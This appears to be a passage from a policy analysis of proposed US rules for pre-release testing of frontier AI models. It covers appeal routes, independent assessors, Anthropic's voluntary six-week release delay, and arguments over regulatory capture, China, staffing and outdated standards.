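Hashim and colleagues don't mention a maximum hold length or a route of appeal under any of the three bills. In their November announcement, the SAFE sponsors promise "due process" but don't describe it.

A time limit on testing is useful only if the law also settles what happens when it runs out. In American merger law, companies usually wait 30 days and can then complete a deal unless the government has asked for more information or gone to court. A similar rule for AI would put pressure on testers to finish. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, a slow or understaffed regulator could keep a harmless model off the market.

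A new law could also give developers broader grounds for appeal than Anthropic had in June. A company can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. Anthropic could still have argued that officials had exceeded their powers.

Courts are poorly suited to settling disputes over a model's success rate on a test. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and the model may be out of date before they rule. An appeal would be quicker if a separate team repeated the disputed test, using both sides' tools and an agreed number of attempts.

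### Strengthening the executive order

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar that would not require a new law. Its main criticism of the June order is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets and applies the hacking threshold, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

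The second proposal concerns the "trusted partners" who get powerful models early. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing them, after consulting the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. A company left off the list could then cite the published criteria in its complaint.

In the example above, a research centre could check whether the government's 20% figure was sound, and a developer might accept a correction from it more readily than from the agency that set the threshold. But these centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The proposals also cover only the order's hacking tests, so they wouldn't help with a disputed claim about biology. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable.

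### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer doesn't need a law or a government finding to hold back its own model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for models that capable. The company had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson reports that the delay gives researchers six more weeks and Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied in January.

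Anthropic probably took this substantial step faster than a regulator could have. The step also covered use inside the company, which officials can't easily see. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture work there with access similar to an employee's, so some outsiders can follow what happens next.

But Anthropic thought the models were capable enough to need better safeguards, whereas the developer in the example thinks its model is below the threshold and sees no reason to wait. Anthropic also chose the standard, the length of the delay and the test for ending it. Its competitors don't have to delay their own releases, and Johnson writes that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while rivals overtook it. A voluntary delay can therefore help when the developer recognises a danger, but it can't resolve a dispute about whether the danger exists.

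### Arguments against binding review

The largest companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's draft bill gives the charge some support because it would let labs pay their own evaluators. The payment couldn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still go easy on a client. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That might happen if a court decided that the narrow new standard had replaced officials' existing powers.

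Supporters of stricter rules reply that the government should set the standards itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made this case to Senate leaders in a joint September letter with groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is a good argument for SAFE's approach to testing over FRONTIER's, although the July version of FRONTIER required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

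Government testing makes political misuse a bigger concern. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, could hold back a disfavoured company's model or let a friend's through. But officials already have a cruder version of this power, which they used in June without publishing a technical case. Written reasons, public standards and an appeal would make abuse easier to prove. These safeguards would work only if Congress also limited the use of export controls to control releases, because an official who couldn't meet the new standard could otherwise send another export-control letter.

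Others fear that delays would help China. Amodei himself rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. AISI estimated that the leading open models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a 60-day hold would equal about 30% to 50% of that lead. But a company could keep working on its next model during the hold, so its lead in the laboratory wouldn't necessarily shrink by as much. The company would lose revenue, and defenders would go without a useful tool for two months. The concern about China is a much stronger objection to another part of SAFE, which would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models improve.

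Staffing may be the most serious practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI's capacity to run tests limits the strength of any requirement to pass them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) put the centre's funding at $15 million a year, and the Associated Press later reported $10 million. In their June draft, Trahan and Obernolte proposed authorising $100 million a year and letting CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Without that money, a licensing system would either delay releases for lack of testers or approve models after shallow tests. Shallow testing would be worse than the present arrangement in one respect, because developers could cite the approval as proof of safety.

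Finally, rules can go out of date before they take effect. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supported the July version of FRONTIER. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing private verifiers, who could change their tests without waiting for Congress. A regulator could also update its thresholds if the law allowed, and Jacobs says SAFE is "built to adapt".

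Most of SAFE's measures, however, would not start for 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the standards took effect, officials could stop a release over a disputed 20% result only if they were willing to call it an emergency.
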